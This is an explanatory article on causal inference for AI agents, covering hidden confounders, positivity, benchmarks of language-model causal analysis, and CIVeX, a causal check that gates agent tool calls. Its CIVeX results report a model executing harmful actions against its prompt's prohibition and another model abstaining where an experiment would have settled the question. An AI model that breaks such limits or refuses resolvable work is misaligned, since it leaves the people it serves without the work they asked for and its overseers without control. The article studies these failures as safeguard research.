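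Henckel, Würtzen and Weichwald (2024), in *Adjustment Identification Distance*, provide a way around this. Their framework uses a rule to choose a formula from the drawn graph and a separate program to verify that formula on the true graph. If the rule is to adjust for parents, the result is Peters and Bühlmann's distance. A developer can use a rule closer to what analysts do, such as choosing the most precise adjustment set, and can count only the effects of interest. Counting only the effect of hours on scores gives 0 for the omitted arrow and 1 for H.

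These numbers count errors, but they aren't distances in the geometric sense, because swapping the true and the drawn graph changes the result. *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) shows that averaging the two directions doesn't produce a distance either, because going through a third graph can then give a smaller total than comparing the two graphs directly.

### Evidence that can expose a hidden cause

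For the education authority the true graph is unknown, so finding H takes evidence from outside the six variables. A negative control is a variable that the treatment can't affect but that shares the suspected hidden cause. Marc Lipsitch, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Ted Cohen made the case for using them in epidemiology in 2010. In the tutoring example, last year's exam score could serve, if tutoring began only afterwards:

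```
P = A + U2 - 3H + noise             last year's exam score
```

Without H, the graph predicts that P and hours are independent given parental education. With H, an extra hour this year predicts a score one point lower last year. Tutoring this year can't have caused that, so something else must connect the two. The missing cause therefore shows up as a violated independence. The control also gives the size of the bias here, and subtracting −1 from the estimate of 0 gives the true effect of 1. That correction works only because H lowers both years' scores equally. If the difficulties had begun this year, last year's score would look normal and the control would not detect them.

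Without a suitable control, an analyst can ask how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett published a method for linear regression in 2020 that needs two quantities. One is the share of the remaining variation in hours that the hidden cause explains after adjustment for education (R²x). The other is the share of the remaining variation in scores that it explains after adjustment for education and hours (R²y). The bias then satisfies

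```
             R²y × R²x     variance of Y given X and A
   bias²  =  ---------  ×  ---------------------------
              1 - R²x         variance of X given A
```

In the example, H explains 1/3 of the remaining variation in hours and 8/11 of that in scores. The remaining variance is 3 for hours and 8.25 for scores, a ratio of 2.75, so the formula gives (8/11 × 1/2) × 2.75 = 1, the bias that turned an effect of 1 into 0.

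In practice nobody knows the two shares, but an expert can compare them with those of a measured variable. Parental education explains 25% of the variation in hours, and 27% of the variation in scores among pupils with equal hours. If learning difficulties explained 33% of the variation in hours, slightly more than education does, they would have to explain 73% of the same variation in scores, almost three times as much as education, to hide an effect of one point. A teacher of these children can judge whether that is plausible.

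The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed in 2017, summarises in one number how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away a result with a yes/no outcome. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)). If tutored pupils pass the exam 1.5 times as often as others after adjustment, the E-value is 1.5 + √0.75, or about 2.4. To explain the whole difference, a hidden cause would need a risk ratio of at least 2.4 with both tutoring and passing, beyond what the measured variables explain. The formula uses only the estimated risk ratio, so two studies with the same estimate get the same E-value even if one adjusted far more carefully. The E-value is also easy to misuse when the agent reports no effect. The standard E-value is then 1 because there is no difference to explain away, but in the tutoring case a hidden cause may be masking an effect.

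A randomised experiment avoids the guesswork because, if the authority assigns tutoring hours by lot, neither H nor anything else about the family influences them. With 200 pupils in each of two groups that differ by one hour of tutoring, the expected difference in scores is 1, with a standard error of 0.35. That result would be hard to reconcile with the agent's figure of zero, and it would show that the graph is wrong without showing where. Experiments also distinguish between equivalent graphs, since setting the hours changes parental education in the fork above but not in the chain.

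### Agents that choose their own experiments

An agent that could run experiments might repair its own graph. Two benchmarks from 2026 test this in simulated worlds, and in both a simple script does about as well as the best agent, or better.

Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, gave agents 15 to 50 observations of four to seven variables and a small budget of interventions. The agents had to submit the graph. The worlds had linear equations and no hidden causes, which suits classical methods. The classical competitor was the PC algorithm, which deletes arrows by testing independences and then orients colliders. A short script then intervened on whichever variable had the most undirected links and checked which neighbours moved. The score is F1 for arrows, counting an arrow only if its direction is right:

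| Method | Without interventions | With interventions |
|---|---|---|
| PC, with the script for interventions | 13.6% | 42.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.1% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| Random graph | 23.6% | 23.6% |

PC gained 29 points from intervening, mostly because it leaves an edge undirected until something settles its direction. The language models gained nothing, and Claude's four-point drop may be due to chance, since there were only eight graphs at each of six difficulty levels. When given access to statistical tests, the models ran more tests, intervened less and scored lower. Claude beat PC at the two levels with only 15 observations, where independence tests have little power. Deb and colleagues call their results a benchmark audit, because the graphs are so dense that random guessing does well, and both models have since been superseded.

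In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a harder problem with hidden causes. A simulated production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has started to underperform. The agent has 15 experiments to find which of about 25 controls will restore it. The names and the story are realistic, but the causal roles are random, so background knowledge doesn't help. An answer is accepted if the fix recovers at least 90% of the possible improvement and the agent's causal explanation is mostly right.

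GPT-6 Astra's answers were accepted in 43% of worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol's in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5's in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%. When only the fix had to work, Astra reached 53%, and a script that ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tests them reached 51%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents because the script keeps all its data in memory, while each turn showed an agent only its latest result and its own notes, so it had to run code to retrieve earlier data. When Astra could see its full history, its acceptance rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%.

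Chen and colleagues also traced where the investigations stopped. The two GPT-6 models tried a control that mattered, on its own, in more than 90% of worlds, but ran a working fix in only about half. Their unsuccessful attempts usually lacked the right dose or a second control. Agents that ran a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, but across all models only 55% of working fixes came with a correct causal explanation. A successful experiment is therefore weak evidence that the agent's graph is right. When there were two independent causes, no model repaired more than 6% of worlds.

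The same models did far better in a companion test that specified which comparison to make. Nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of those questions correctly with their best set-up. An authority that suspects a hidden cause would therefore do better to specify the experiment, such as one extra hour of tutoring assigned at random, and leave only the analysis to the agent.

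## From a valid adjustment set to a correct estimate

An agent can draw the right graph, choose a valid adjustment set and still report a wrong estimate. *So Many Choices*, a guide to adjustment methods, divides the error of an estimate into hidden bias from the study's design, bias from using the wrong statistical model, and noise from a limited sample. A graph check deals only with hidden bias. In the tutoring example, {A} passes the check regardless of how many pupils were tutored or what kind of curve is fitted.

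### Groups without tutored pupils

The adjustment formula compares pupils with different amounts of tutoring within each group, so it requires positivity: every level of tutoring has to occur in every group. Suppose the authority records only whether a pupil has a tutor, and parental education (A) has just three levels. {A} is still a valid set, and the file contains 1,000 pupils:

| Parents' education | Pupils without a tutor | Pupils with a tutor | Average score without | Average score with |
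|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 0 | 40 | unknown |
| Middle | 300 | 100 | 50 | 55 |
| High | 100 | 300 | 60 | 62 |

Tutoring raises scores by 5 points in the middle group and by 2 in the high group. Nobody in the low group has a tutor, so the data don't show what tutoring would do for those 200 pupils, and the adjustment formula is undefined. A standard regression with a separate term for each level of education still gives an estimate of 3.5 points, without a warning. It averages the effects in the other two groups and applies the result to everyone.

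A program that counts the pupils in each cell finds the gap immediately. Somebody then has to decide what to do about it, and the options give different answers:

| Decision | Estimate | Pupils it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the low group | 3.5 | Middle and high groups |
| Ask only about pupils who now have a tutor | 2.75 | The 400 tutored pupils |
| Assume the low group would gain the average of the other two | 3.5 | All |
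| Assume the gain keeps rising as education falls | 4.4 | All |
| Assume only that scores lie between 0 and 100 | −5.2 to 14.8 | All |

Trimming, which means leaving out the low group, is a common remedy. But if the authority is considering paying for tutors for children of less educated parents, trimming removes the pupils it wants to know about.

Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish two reasons for an empty cell. In a deterministic violation, people in the group can't receive the treatment, for instance because no tutor works in their district. More data will never fill such a cell. In a stochastic violation, they could have received it, but by chance nobody in the sample did. A larger sample or a statistical model that uses information from similar groups may help.

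We can't tell from the counts alone which reason applies. In an example from Zivich and colleagues, all 15 people in one group received the treatment. They suppose that each such person in the population has a 1% chance of going without it, and call the sample unlucky, but 86% of samples of 15 from that population would look the same. With the 200 pupils in the tutoring table, a chance of getting a tutor above about 1.5% is unlikely, but a chance of 1% is still quite possible. Somebody who knows the district has to say whether these families could get a tutor at all.

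Adjusting for more variables makes empty cells more common. Ten yes/no variables define 1,024 groups, or about one pupil per group in this file. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) describes how an extra covariate may improve the control of confounding but make positivity harder to satisfy. A graph check shows only the effect on confounding.

Nobody can inspect every cell when there are many variables, but a program can search for the worst ones. Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, extend one such program, PoRT, which works as follows:

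1. For each confounder, fit a decision tree that splits people into groups with different rates of treatment.
2. Flag any group that is larger than a chosen size and has a treatment rate below a chosen threshold.
3. Set aside the confounders that produced a flag, and repeat with pairs of the remaining ones, then with larger combinations up to a chosen limit.

Chatton and colleagues applied the program to 6,224 students in a study of childhood violence and later dating violence. With a minimum group size of 1% and a threshold of 0.7%, it flagged nothing for the total effect. For the effect with religious involvement held at its highest level, which also requires positivity for involvement, it flagged 14 groups. In one group of 57 students, 2% had that level of involvement, just under the threshold of 2.1%. That is presumably a single student, and with one more the group would have passed.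 Chatton and colleagues judged the gap accidental because students can be religious whatever their parents' education, a judgement the program could not have made.

Many researchers skip the check. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a scoping review, found that 68% of studies didn't mention positivity and only 25% reported checking it.

### A curve fitted by a line

Even when every group has enough pupils, an estimate can be wrong because the regression assumes the wrong shape. We change the tutoring equations so that hours and scores both depend on the square of parental education as well:

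```
X = A + A² + U1 + noise                    tutoring hours
Y = 0.5X + 0.5M + A + A² + U2 + noise      exam score
```

The graph is the same, {A} is still valid, and an extra hour still adds one point. But a regression of scores on hours and education gives 1.5, however many pupils it includes, because it removes only the linear part of the confounding. Pupils whose parents have far more or far less education than average have more hours and higher scores than a straight line predicts, which inflates the estimated effect of tutoring. Adding the square of education to the regression brings the estimate back to 1.

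Schuster, Rijnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Misspecification of confounder-exposure and confounder-outcome associations leads to bias in effect estimates*, recommend three ways to look for a curve: plot the data, compare groups along the scale, or add a squared term and see whether its coefficient differs from zero. Which relation needs the right shape depends on the method:

- Regression needs the right shape for confounder and outcome.
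- Weighting by the propensity score, the estimated probability of treatment given the confounders, needs it for confounder and treatment.
- Doubly robust methods combine the two and need only one of the shapes to be right, but when both are wrong they can be more biased than a simpler method.

### What a second calculation can reveal

A checker that reruns the agent's regression gets 1.5 again and reports agreement. CALVER's numerical check, which recomputes an estimate from the agent's adjustment set, is useful here only if it doesn't repeat the agent's assumption about the shape. It could instead compare pupils within narrow bands of education and average the slopes. As the bands get narrower, the result approaches 1, and the mismatch with 1.5 shows that something is wrong with the model.

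The bands have to be narrow. With the original straight-line equations, ordinary regression gives exactly 1, but splitting pupils into two halves by parental education gives 1.15, and splitting them into four equal bands gives 1.07. Wide bands leave some confounding because education still varies within each band, but narrow bands produce empty cells. Merging groups to get rid of an empty cell involves the same trade-off.

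The same recalculation also shows the problem with the three education levels, because it gives no value for the low group, while the regression returned 3.5. A program can report both kinds of mismatch, but choosing between a curve and a line, or between extrapolating and trimming, requires a reason from outside the calculation.

### CausalVerify: code that runs and returns the wrong number

*CausalVerify*, published in September 2026, shows how often language models make mistakes at this stage. Zhang and colleagues separately score whether the model recognises the right method, specifies the design correctly, writes code that runs, and recovers the target estimate. Of 700 attempts by seven models, 274 produced no working code, and 15.5% of the 426 analyses that ran failed verification.

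The 15.5% figure depends heavily on which models are included. One weak model, Kimi, produced 35 of the 66 failures, and without it the share falls to 8.1%. The figure also depends on the scoring, which Zhang and colleagues revised after collecting most of the outputs. Their revisions lowered the share from 56.1% to 33.1% and then to 15.5%, although the ranking of the models was the same under the first and last versions.

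Most of the 66 failures had little to do with causal graphs. The model reported the wrong coefficient in 26, never reported the effect in 15, and used the wrong time window or scale in 11.

A second experiment tested how much a correct design helps. Zhang and colleagues built synthetic datasets with the research designs of 23 published studies. Nine models read a description of each study, committed to a design before seeing any data, and then wrote code to carry it out. In a separate run, the models instead received the reference design and its conventions, such as the units and the form of the standard error. An answer counted as correct only if the estimate was within half a standard error of the reference and the standard error was also close.

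The models recovered both numbers in 15.0% of cases with their own designs and in 51.5% with the reference design and conventions. The experiment can't separate the effect of the design from that of the conventions because the models received them together.

The remaining 48.5% were probably mostly scripts that didn't run. In the 66 combinations of model and study where the code ran both times, the success rate rose from 35.9% to 98.5%. Each model had one attempt, limited output length and only a few permitted software packages, so an agent that can debug its code would probably do much better. A crash is also less dangerous than a wrong estimate because the supervisor can see it.

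Another reason for caution is that agents based on Claude wrote the reference designs, and the two Claude models did best with them. Excluding those two models, the success rate rose from 9.3% to 39.4%. On six studies added later, it rose from 6.1% to 24.1%, but on the two most recent of these, the entire gain came from the Claude models.

Some wrong results looked ordinary. In an earlier trial, two models from different companies reported an effect of 5.075 where the reference was 1.428. The task was a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a threshold, and their code kept only about 21 effective observations. In another case, the estimate and its standard error were both about 1,055 times too large because the instructions left the units unclear. Their ratio, which determines statistical significance, hardly changed, so only a comparison with the expected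 size of the effect revealed the problem.

Telling a model that its result is wrong rarely leads to a correct one. Zhang and colleagues allowed one revision of each of 141 failed analyses. Revision produced at least one correct result in 22.9% of the analyses whose code hadn't run, but in only 7.1% of those whose code had run but got every result wrong.

*CausalVerify* covers regression discontinuities, instruments, event studies (how an outcome moves around a date) and difference-in-differences (how much more one group changes than another). It leaves out matching, propensity scores and other ways of adjusting for covariates, so its results apply to the tutoring analysis only by analogy.

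### CausalReasoningBenchmark: the design and the estimate scored apart

*CausalReasoningBenchmark*, first published in February 2026, does include covariate adjustment, in 40 of its 174 questions. Sawarni and colleagues compiled the questions, which cover 139 real datasets from 73 political science papers and three textbooks. The model gets a question, the data and a description of the variables, and must return a structured design and an estimate with a standard error.

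Scoring the design resembles a graph check but doesn't use a graph. The model's control variables must include a minimal sufficient set and exclude a list of harmful ones, such as mediators and colliders, but may otherwise vary. The treatment, outcome, strategy and type of effect must each match the reference. A separate score compares the estimate with the result of a reference script.

GPT-5.3 got only 38% of the designs fully right but did better on the estimates. The median error was 13.5%, and 83.3% of the estimates fell inside the reference's 95% confidence interval. Only two of the 174 results were statistically significant in the wrong direction.

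Part of the gap comes from labels. On the 44 regression discontinuity questions, the model chose the right strategy 95.5% of the time but got the full design right only 11.4% of the time. On 28 of these questions, it labeled the effect a local average treatment effect, the term for an effect on people whose treatment an instrument changes, while the reference label was conditional average treatment effect. A wrong label can mislead readers about whom the effect applies to, but it needn't change the estimate.

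The model also did better on the covariate adjustment questions than its score suggests. It named the correct strategy for only 40% of them, but all 24 errors came from versions of one textbook study, about home visits and children's cognitive development. The model mistook the study for a randomised trial and adjusted for nothing, when it should have adjusted for 25 baseline variables. The median error in the estimates across all 40 questions was still only 4.0%, so some of the estimates that used the wrong design must have been close.

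### Which failures a graph check would catch

Sawarni and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies more in the details of the design than in estimation. Zhang and colleagues find that many analyses fail even when the models are given the reference design. Differences between the tests partly explain these differing findings. GPT-5.3 could inspect the data and run its code before answering, while the models in *CausalVerify* had to write a script without seeing the data. The paired experiment in *CausalVerify* also accepted estimates only within half a standard error, about a quarter of the distance that a 95% confidence interval allows.

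A model may also fail to use a correct graph. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the true graph and let it run experiments to estimate each variable's direct effect. Holding the other variables fixed would have isolated these effects, but the model didn't do so in any of 15 runs.

The mistakes that the two benchmarks counted need different checks:

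| Mistake | Cases | Would a graph check catch it? | What else could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary controls missing | 42, Sawarni and colleagues | Yes, if the graph shows the confounding | An expert's list of confounders |
| Harmful controls included | 10, Sawarni and colleagues | Yes, if the graph has the relevant arrows | The dates of the measurements |
| Wrong treatment variable | 22, Sawarni and colleagues | No | Comparison with the question |
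| Wrong type of effect named | 44, Sawarni and colleagues | No | Comparison with the question |
| Wrong coefficient reported | 26, Zhang and colleagues | No | Recomputing the estimate |
| Wrong time window or scale | 11, Zhang and colleagues | No | Recomputing with agreed units |

The 24 answers about home visits probably make up more than half of the 42 cases with missing controls. The program would reject the empty adjustment set if it were given a graph in which birth weight and the mother's education influence both the visits and the child's development. But a model that treats the visits as random would leave out the arrows into them when drawing its own graph, and the empty set would pass.

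## Using the checks to decide whether an agent may act

If the education authority receives a wrong report on tutoring, it can question the report before spending money. An agent that can call tools may act on the same reasoning at once, for instance by booking tutors or changing a database. The usual safeguards check whether a tool call has the right format, whether policy permits it and where its inputs came from. A call can pass all these checks and still have the opposite effect to the one inferred from the logs.

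Suppose an agent wants to add an index to a database table. An index is a lookup structure that speeds up searches but slows down writing. The logs cover 200 tables, and response times improved by an average of 6 milliseconds in tables with the index and 2 in the others, so the index appears to save 4 milliseconds. But the company also moved half of the tables to faster servers that month, and its engineers mostly indexed the tables they were moving:

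| | Tables with index | Average saving | Tables without index | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | 80 | 8 ms | 20 | 10 ms |
| Not moved | 20 | −2 ms | 80 | 0 ms |

In both rows, the index makes the table 2 milliseconds slower.

### From an action to a verdict

Rovai (2026), in *CIVeX*, describes a program that runs a causal check before any tool call that would change something. It works as follows:

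1. The agent states which variable it will change, the new value, the outcome it wants to improve, the cost, and whether the action is reversible.
2. CIVeX translates this into a causal query, here the effect of do(index = 1) on the time saved.
3. It looks for a valid backdoor or front-door formula on a committed graph, meaning one that somebody fixed in advance and that the program can't alter.
4. If it finds one, it estimates the effect from the logs and computes a one-sided 95% lower bound. If the graph and the statistical model are right, the true effect lies below this bound at most 5% of the time.
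5. It returns one of four verdicts:

| Is the effect identifiable on the graph? | Other conditions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The bound reaches the required benefit and the cost is within its limit | Execute |
| Yes | The bound is too low or the cost too high | Reject |
| No | The action is reversible and the cost is within its limit | Experiment |
| No | The action is irreversible or the cost too high | Abstain |

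Rovai's own example is also a database index. In the committed graph, the number of queries and the number of writes each influence both the use of an index and the time saved. Adjusting for both gives an estimate of +3.10 milliseconds, with a lower bound of +2.85. The lower bound exceeds the required benefit of zero, and the cost of 0.05 is below the limit of 0.5, so the verdict is "execute". CIVeX issues a certificate with the graph, the assumptions, the adjustment set, the estimate, the lower bound and a fingerprint of the data, so an auditor can repeat the decision.

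CIVeX may reject an action because the data haven't shown that it helps, even if the action isn't harmful. For example, it would reject the index if there were so few logs that the same estimate of +3.10 had a bound of −0.10. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) traces the principle of acting only on a high-confidence bound to work by Philip Thomas and colleagues from 2015 and 2019, whose algorithms return a solution only when there is enough evidence that it meets the user's constraints.

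### The same index with a hidden common cause

If the logs record which tables moved to faster servers, the graph can include the move, and CIVeX can adjust for it. If they don't, an engineer who knows about the moves can draw a two-headed arrow between the index and the time saved. No adjustment set blocks that path, and this graph has no mediator for the front-door formula, so CIVeX does not compute the +3.10. Because an index takes few resources and is easy to remove, the verdict changes from "execute" to "experiment". For an irreversible action, such as deleting old logs, it would be "abstain".

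In the experiment, engineers add the index to tables chosen at random, so the two-headed arrow no longer applies. CIVeX runs again on the new data and executes the action if the lower bound is at least zero.

If the graph omits the two-headed arrow, the lower bound gives no protection, because it allows only for sampling error. In the example with 200 tables, more logs would move both the estimate and its bound closer to +4, although the true effect is −2.

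Rovai proves that CIVeX has at most a 5% probability of executing a harmful action if the graph is correct, positivity holds, one action doesn't affect another, and the bound holds as often as stated. The 5% applies to all the actions an agent proposes, not just those CIVeX executes. Out of 1,000 proposals, CIVeX could execute 50 harmful ones, and if it executed only 100, half would be harmful. Rovai sometimes describes the limit as a rate per execution, which the proof doesn't support.

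### Results, with and without the experiment

Rovai tested CIVeX on 1,890 simulated actions, such as adding indexes, restarting services and migrating data. About half were beneficial. In 1,050 cases, any hidden confounding was moderate. In the other 840, a strong hidden cause reversed the apparent effect in the logs. CIVeX executed no harmful actions in either group.

Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same actions. Their prompts included the committed graph, a statistical summary of the logs, two worked examples, and an instruction to reason step by step before giving one of the four verdicts. The score adds the size of the effect for each right decision. It subtracts the full effect for a harmful execution and 30% of it for a missed opportunity, and each execution also costs 0.05. With strong confounding, the results were:

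| Method | Harmful and executed | Beneficial and executed | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the effects | 0.0% | 54.5% | 100.0% | 2.76 |
| CIVeX | 0.0% | 39.4% | 84.9% | 2.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.0% | 28.0% | 72.2% | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 20.0% | 65.2% | 1.65 |
| CIVeX without experiments | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.5% | 0.99 |
| Always abstaining | 0.0% | 0.0% | 45.5% | 0.99 |
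| PolicyGate, which follows the association in the logs | 28.3% | 6.9% | 24.0% | −0.27 |

The rows for the two Claude models cover only five of the seven rounds, because the budget for calling them ran out. Opus was as safe as CIVeX here, but it often abstained where an experiment would have settled the question. The prompt may have encouraged this by advising the model to abstain when in doubt. With moderate confounding, Opus scored 2.28 against CIVeX's 2.29, with 0.2% harmful executions. Sonnet executed harmful actions in 2.3% of those cases, even though its prompt prohibited execution when the lower bound was negative. Rovai limits the conclusion to these two models and prompts, and newer models may well do better. But CIVeX's rule is short enough for a program to apply without error, so there is little reason to leave it to a language model.

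CIVeX's caution lowers its score when the logs are roughly right. With moderate confounding, PolicyGate got every decision right and scored 2.90, compared with 2.29 for CIVeX.

With strong confounding, the whole gain over always abstaining comes from the experiments. When Rovai replaced every "experiment" verdict with "abstain", CIVeX executed nothing and its score fell from 2.23 to 0.99. With moderate confounding, however, its certificates raised the score from 1.43 to 2.04 without any experiments. The experiments were also idealised, as Rovai acknowledges, because the simulator supplied a second dataset with the action assigned at random. A real experiment on a company's database takes time, slows some customers down and may fail. The 84.9% accuracy is therefore better evidence for the value of a readily available trial than for the value of the graph check.

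The absence of harmful executions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the 1,890 cases came from only seven random seeds. If the cases were independent, the true rate could still be up to 0.16%. Treating each seed as one observation raises that upper limit to 42.9%, the figure Rovai recommends for anyone who wants to generalise.

One test used real logs from the online shop ZOZOTOWN, which had shown some of its recommendations at random. CIVeX approved none of the unpopular items, while half of the items that a naive reading of the click rates approved were unpopular. Both methods judged 56.2% of the 48 items correctly. By our arithmetic, these percentages are possible only if CIVeX approved no items.

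Rovai also tested CIVeX on incomplete graphs by removing measured confounders. Each time, a two-headed arrow between action and outcome replaced them, so the graph still showed that a hidden cause existed. CIVeX executed nothing harmful, and its beneficial executions fell from 32.4% to 17.9% of cases. The test shows that CIVeX handles a hidden cause well when the graph marks it, but not what it does when nobody has thought of that cause. *Who Verifies the Graph?* (Rovai, 2026) has since reported that the guarantee fails when the committed graph is wrong.

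### Who writes the graph and who signs it

The agent that proposes an action should not also write the graph, because the check would then test the action only against the agent's own assumptions. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) also points out that a language model may recognise that two variables are related but misjudge whether the link is direct or which way it points.

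*DoWhy: Addressing Challenges in Expressing and Validating Causal Assumptions* (Sharma, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2021) reports that even specialists often struggle to decide which variables belong in a graph, and that some confuse correlation with causation. It suggests software that draws out an expert's knowledge through what-if scenarios. For a graph that controls actions, the most useful question is probably why people took this action in the past. The engineers who added the indexes can answer it, and their answer would reveal the server moves.

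An agent could still be free to add a two-headed arrow between an action and its outcome, because a mistake there usually leads to an unnecessary experiment or a missed opportunity. A person should approve deleting or reversing an arrow, because either change can turn a refusal into an execution. If experts disagree, CIVeX can take several graphs and execute only when the effect is identifiable on all of them and the lowest bound is high enough. This helps only if one of the graphs is right, and Rovai's tests used a single graph each time.

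Banks have long faced a similar problem with statistical models. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which US regulators revised in April 2026, recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. It also warns of conflicts of interest between model developers and validators. By analogy, the engineers who want the agent to take over their indexing could draft the graph, but somebody else should sign it. The guidance isn't binding, and it excludes agentic AI as too new. The OCC, another of these regulators, says in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

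Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, has published a governance framework for AI agents that it calls the first of its kind (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). On accountability, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the framework advises organisations to allocate responsibility clearly, define checkpoints that need human approval, audit regularly, and allow for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Someone who has to approve hundreds of certificates a day will soon stop reading them, so it is probably better to have one person examine the graph thoroughly before the agent uses it and sign a list of the missing arrows on which its verdicts depend. In Rovai's index example, the most important entry would be that indexing and time saved have no hidden common cause, with the reason for believing this.

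### When to review the graph

Rovai outlines a procedure for maintaining the graph but has not built it. Experts propose a graph, using evidence from earlier trials where it exists. Someone then tests it against experimental data not used to draw it, or calculates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the result. A registry stores each signed and dated version. Software monitors the adjustment variables, and a marked change in their distribution triggers a new review.

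That monitoring would have missed the server moves, because nobody had recorded them. The graph therefore also needs a review whenever people change how they choose the action, even if the data look the same. The agent causes such a change when it starts adding indexes, because the logs then include its own choices, which a graph of how engineers chose tables does not describe.

The Federal Reserve's guidance calls for validation before first use but allows exceptions for urgent needs, with limits on use or closer monitoring. An agent with an unreviewed graph could similarly be restricted to reversible actions.

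A team can also test the whole procedure on simulated logs for which it knows the true effect. *Effect-Level Validation for Causal Discovery in Interactive Telemetry* (2026) did this for data on players' behaviour in online games. When there was no effect to find, the first check rejected 877 of 900 analyses, and the remaining 23 failed later checks. When the effect was identifiable, 85.4% of the analyses were safe to use. These figures apply to the simulated causes, which may differ from those in a real system.

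### When a trial should replace the argument

Rich logs are a poor substitute for a trial when a complex program chose who got the treatment. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, compared 663 randomised advertising trials at Facebook with estimates from the same campaigns that ignored the random control group. They had more than 5,000 variables about each user and used two methods of adjustment, one based on machine learning and one on matching similar users. These are the median increases that each method attributed to the advertisements:

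| Outcome | Randomised trial | Machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as page views | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. An auction decides which advertisement each user sees, and platforms typically don't keep the details of each auction. Agents may create the same problem if their logs record what they did but not everything that influenced their choices.

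Results in medicine are more favourable. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, reviewed 106 cases in which researchers had tried to reproduce a particular trial with observational data. In 79% of them, the two results differed by no more than chance would explain. The correlation between the results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 in the 62 cases that followed the trial's design most closely. However, the researchers had a published trial to imitate, and only 17 of the 49 studies had publicly registered their protocol. Nearly all the treatments were drugs, and the review excluded educational interventions because they are hard to standardise, so it offers little reassurance about tutoring.

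The case for a trial is strongest when nobody can explain how people or programs chose the action in the past, when a plausible hidden cause could reverse the verdict, and when the agent will repeat the action often enough to justify the trial. The trial also has to be feasible. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) names irreversible actions, dependence on outside systems and cost as the main obstacles to experimenting with agents' workflows. If an action is irreversible and its effect isn't identifiable, CIVeX abstains, and a person has to take responsibility for the decision.

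Tutoring meets these conditions. If the graph omits the pupils' learning difficulties (H), the estimate centres on 0.00, and CIVeX would reject an extra hour of tutoring about 19 times in 20, no matter how many records the authority collected. In a trial with 200 pupils in each group, the lower bound would be above zero nearly nine times in ten, and the authority wouldn't need to know why families buy tutoring.
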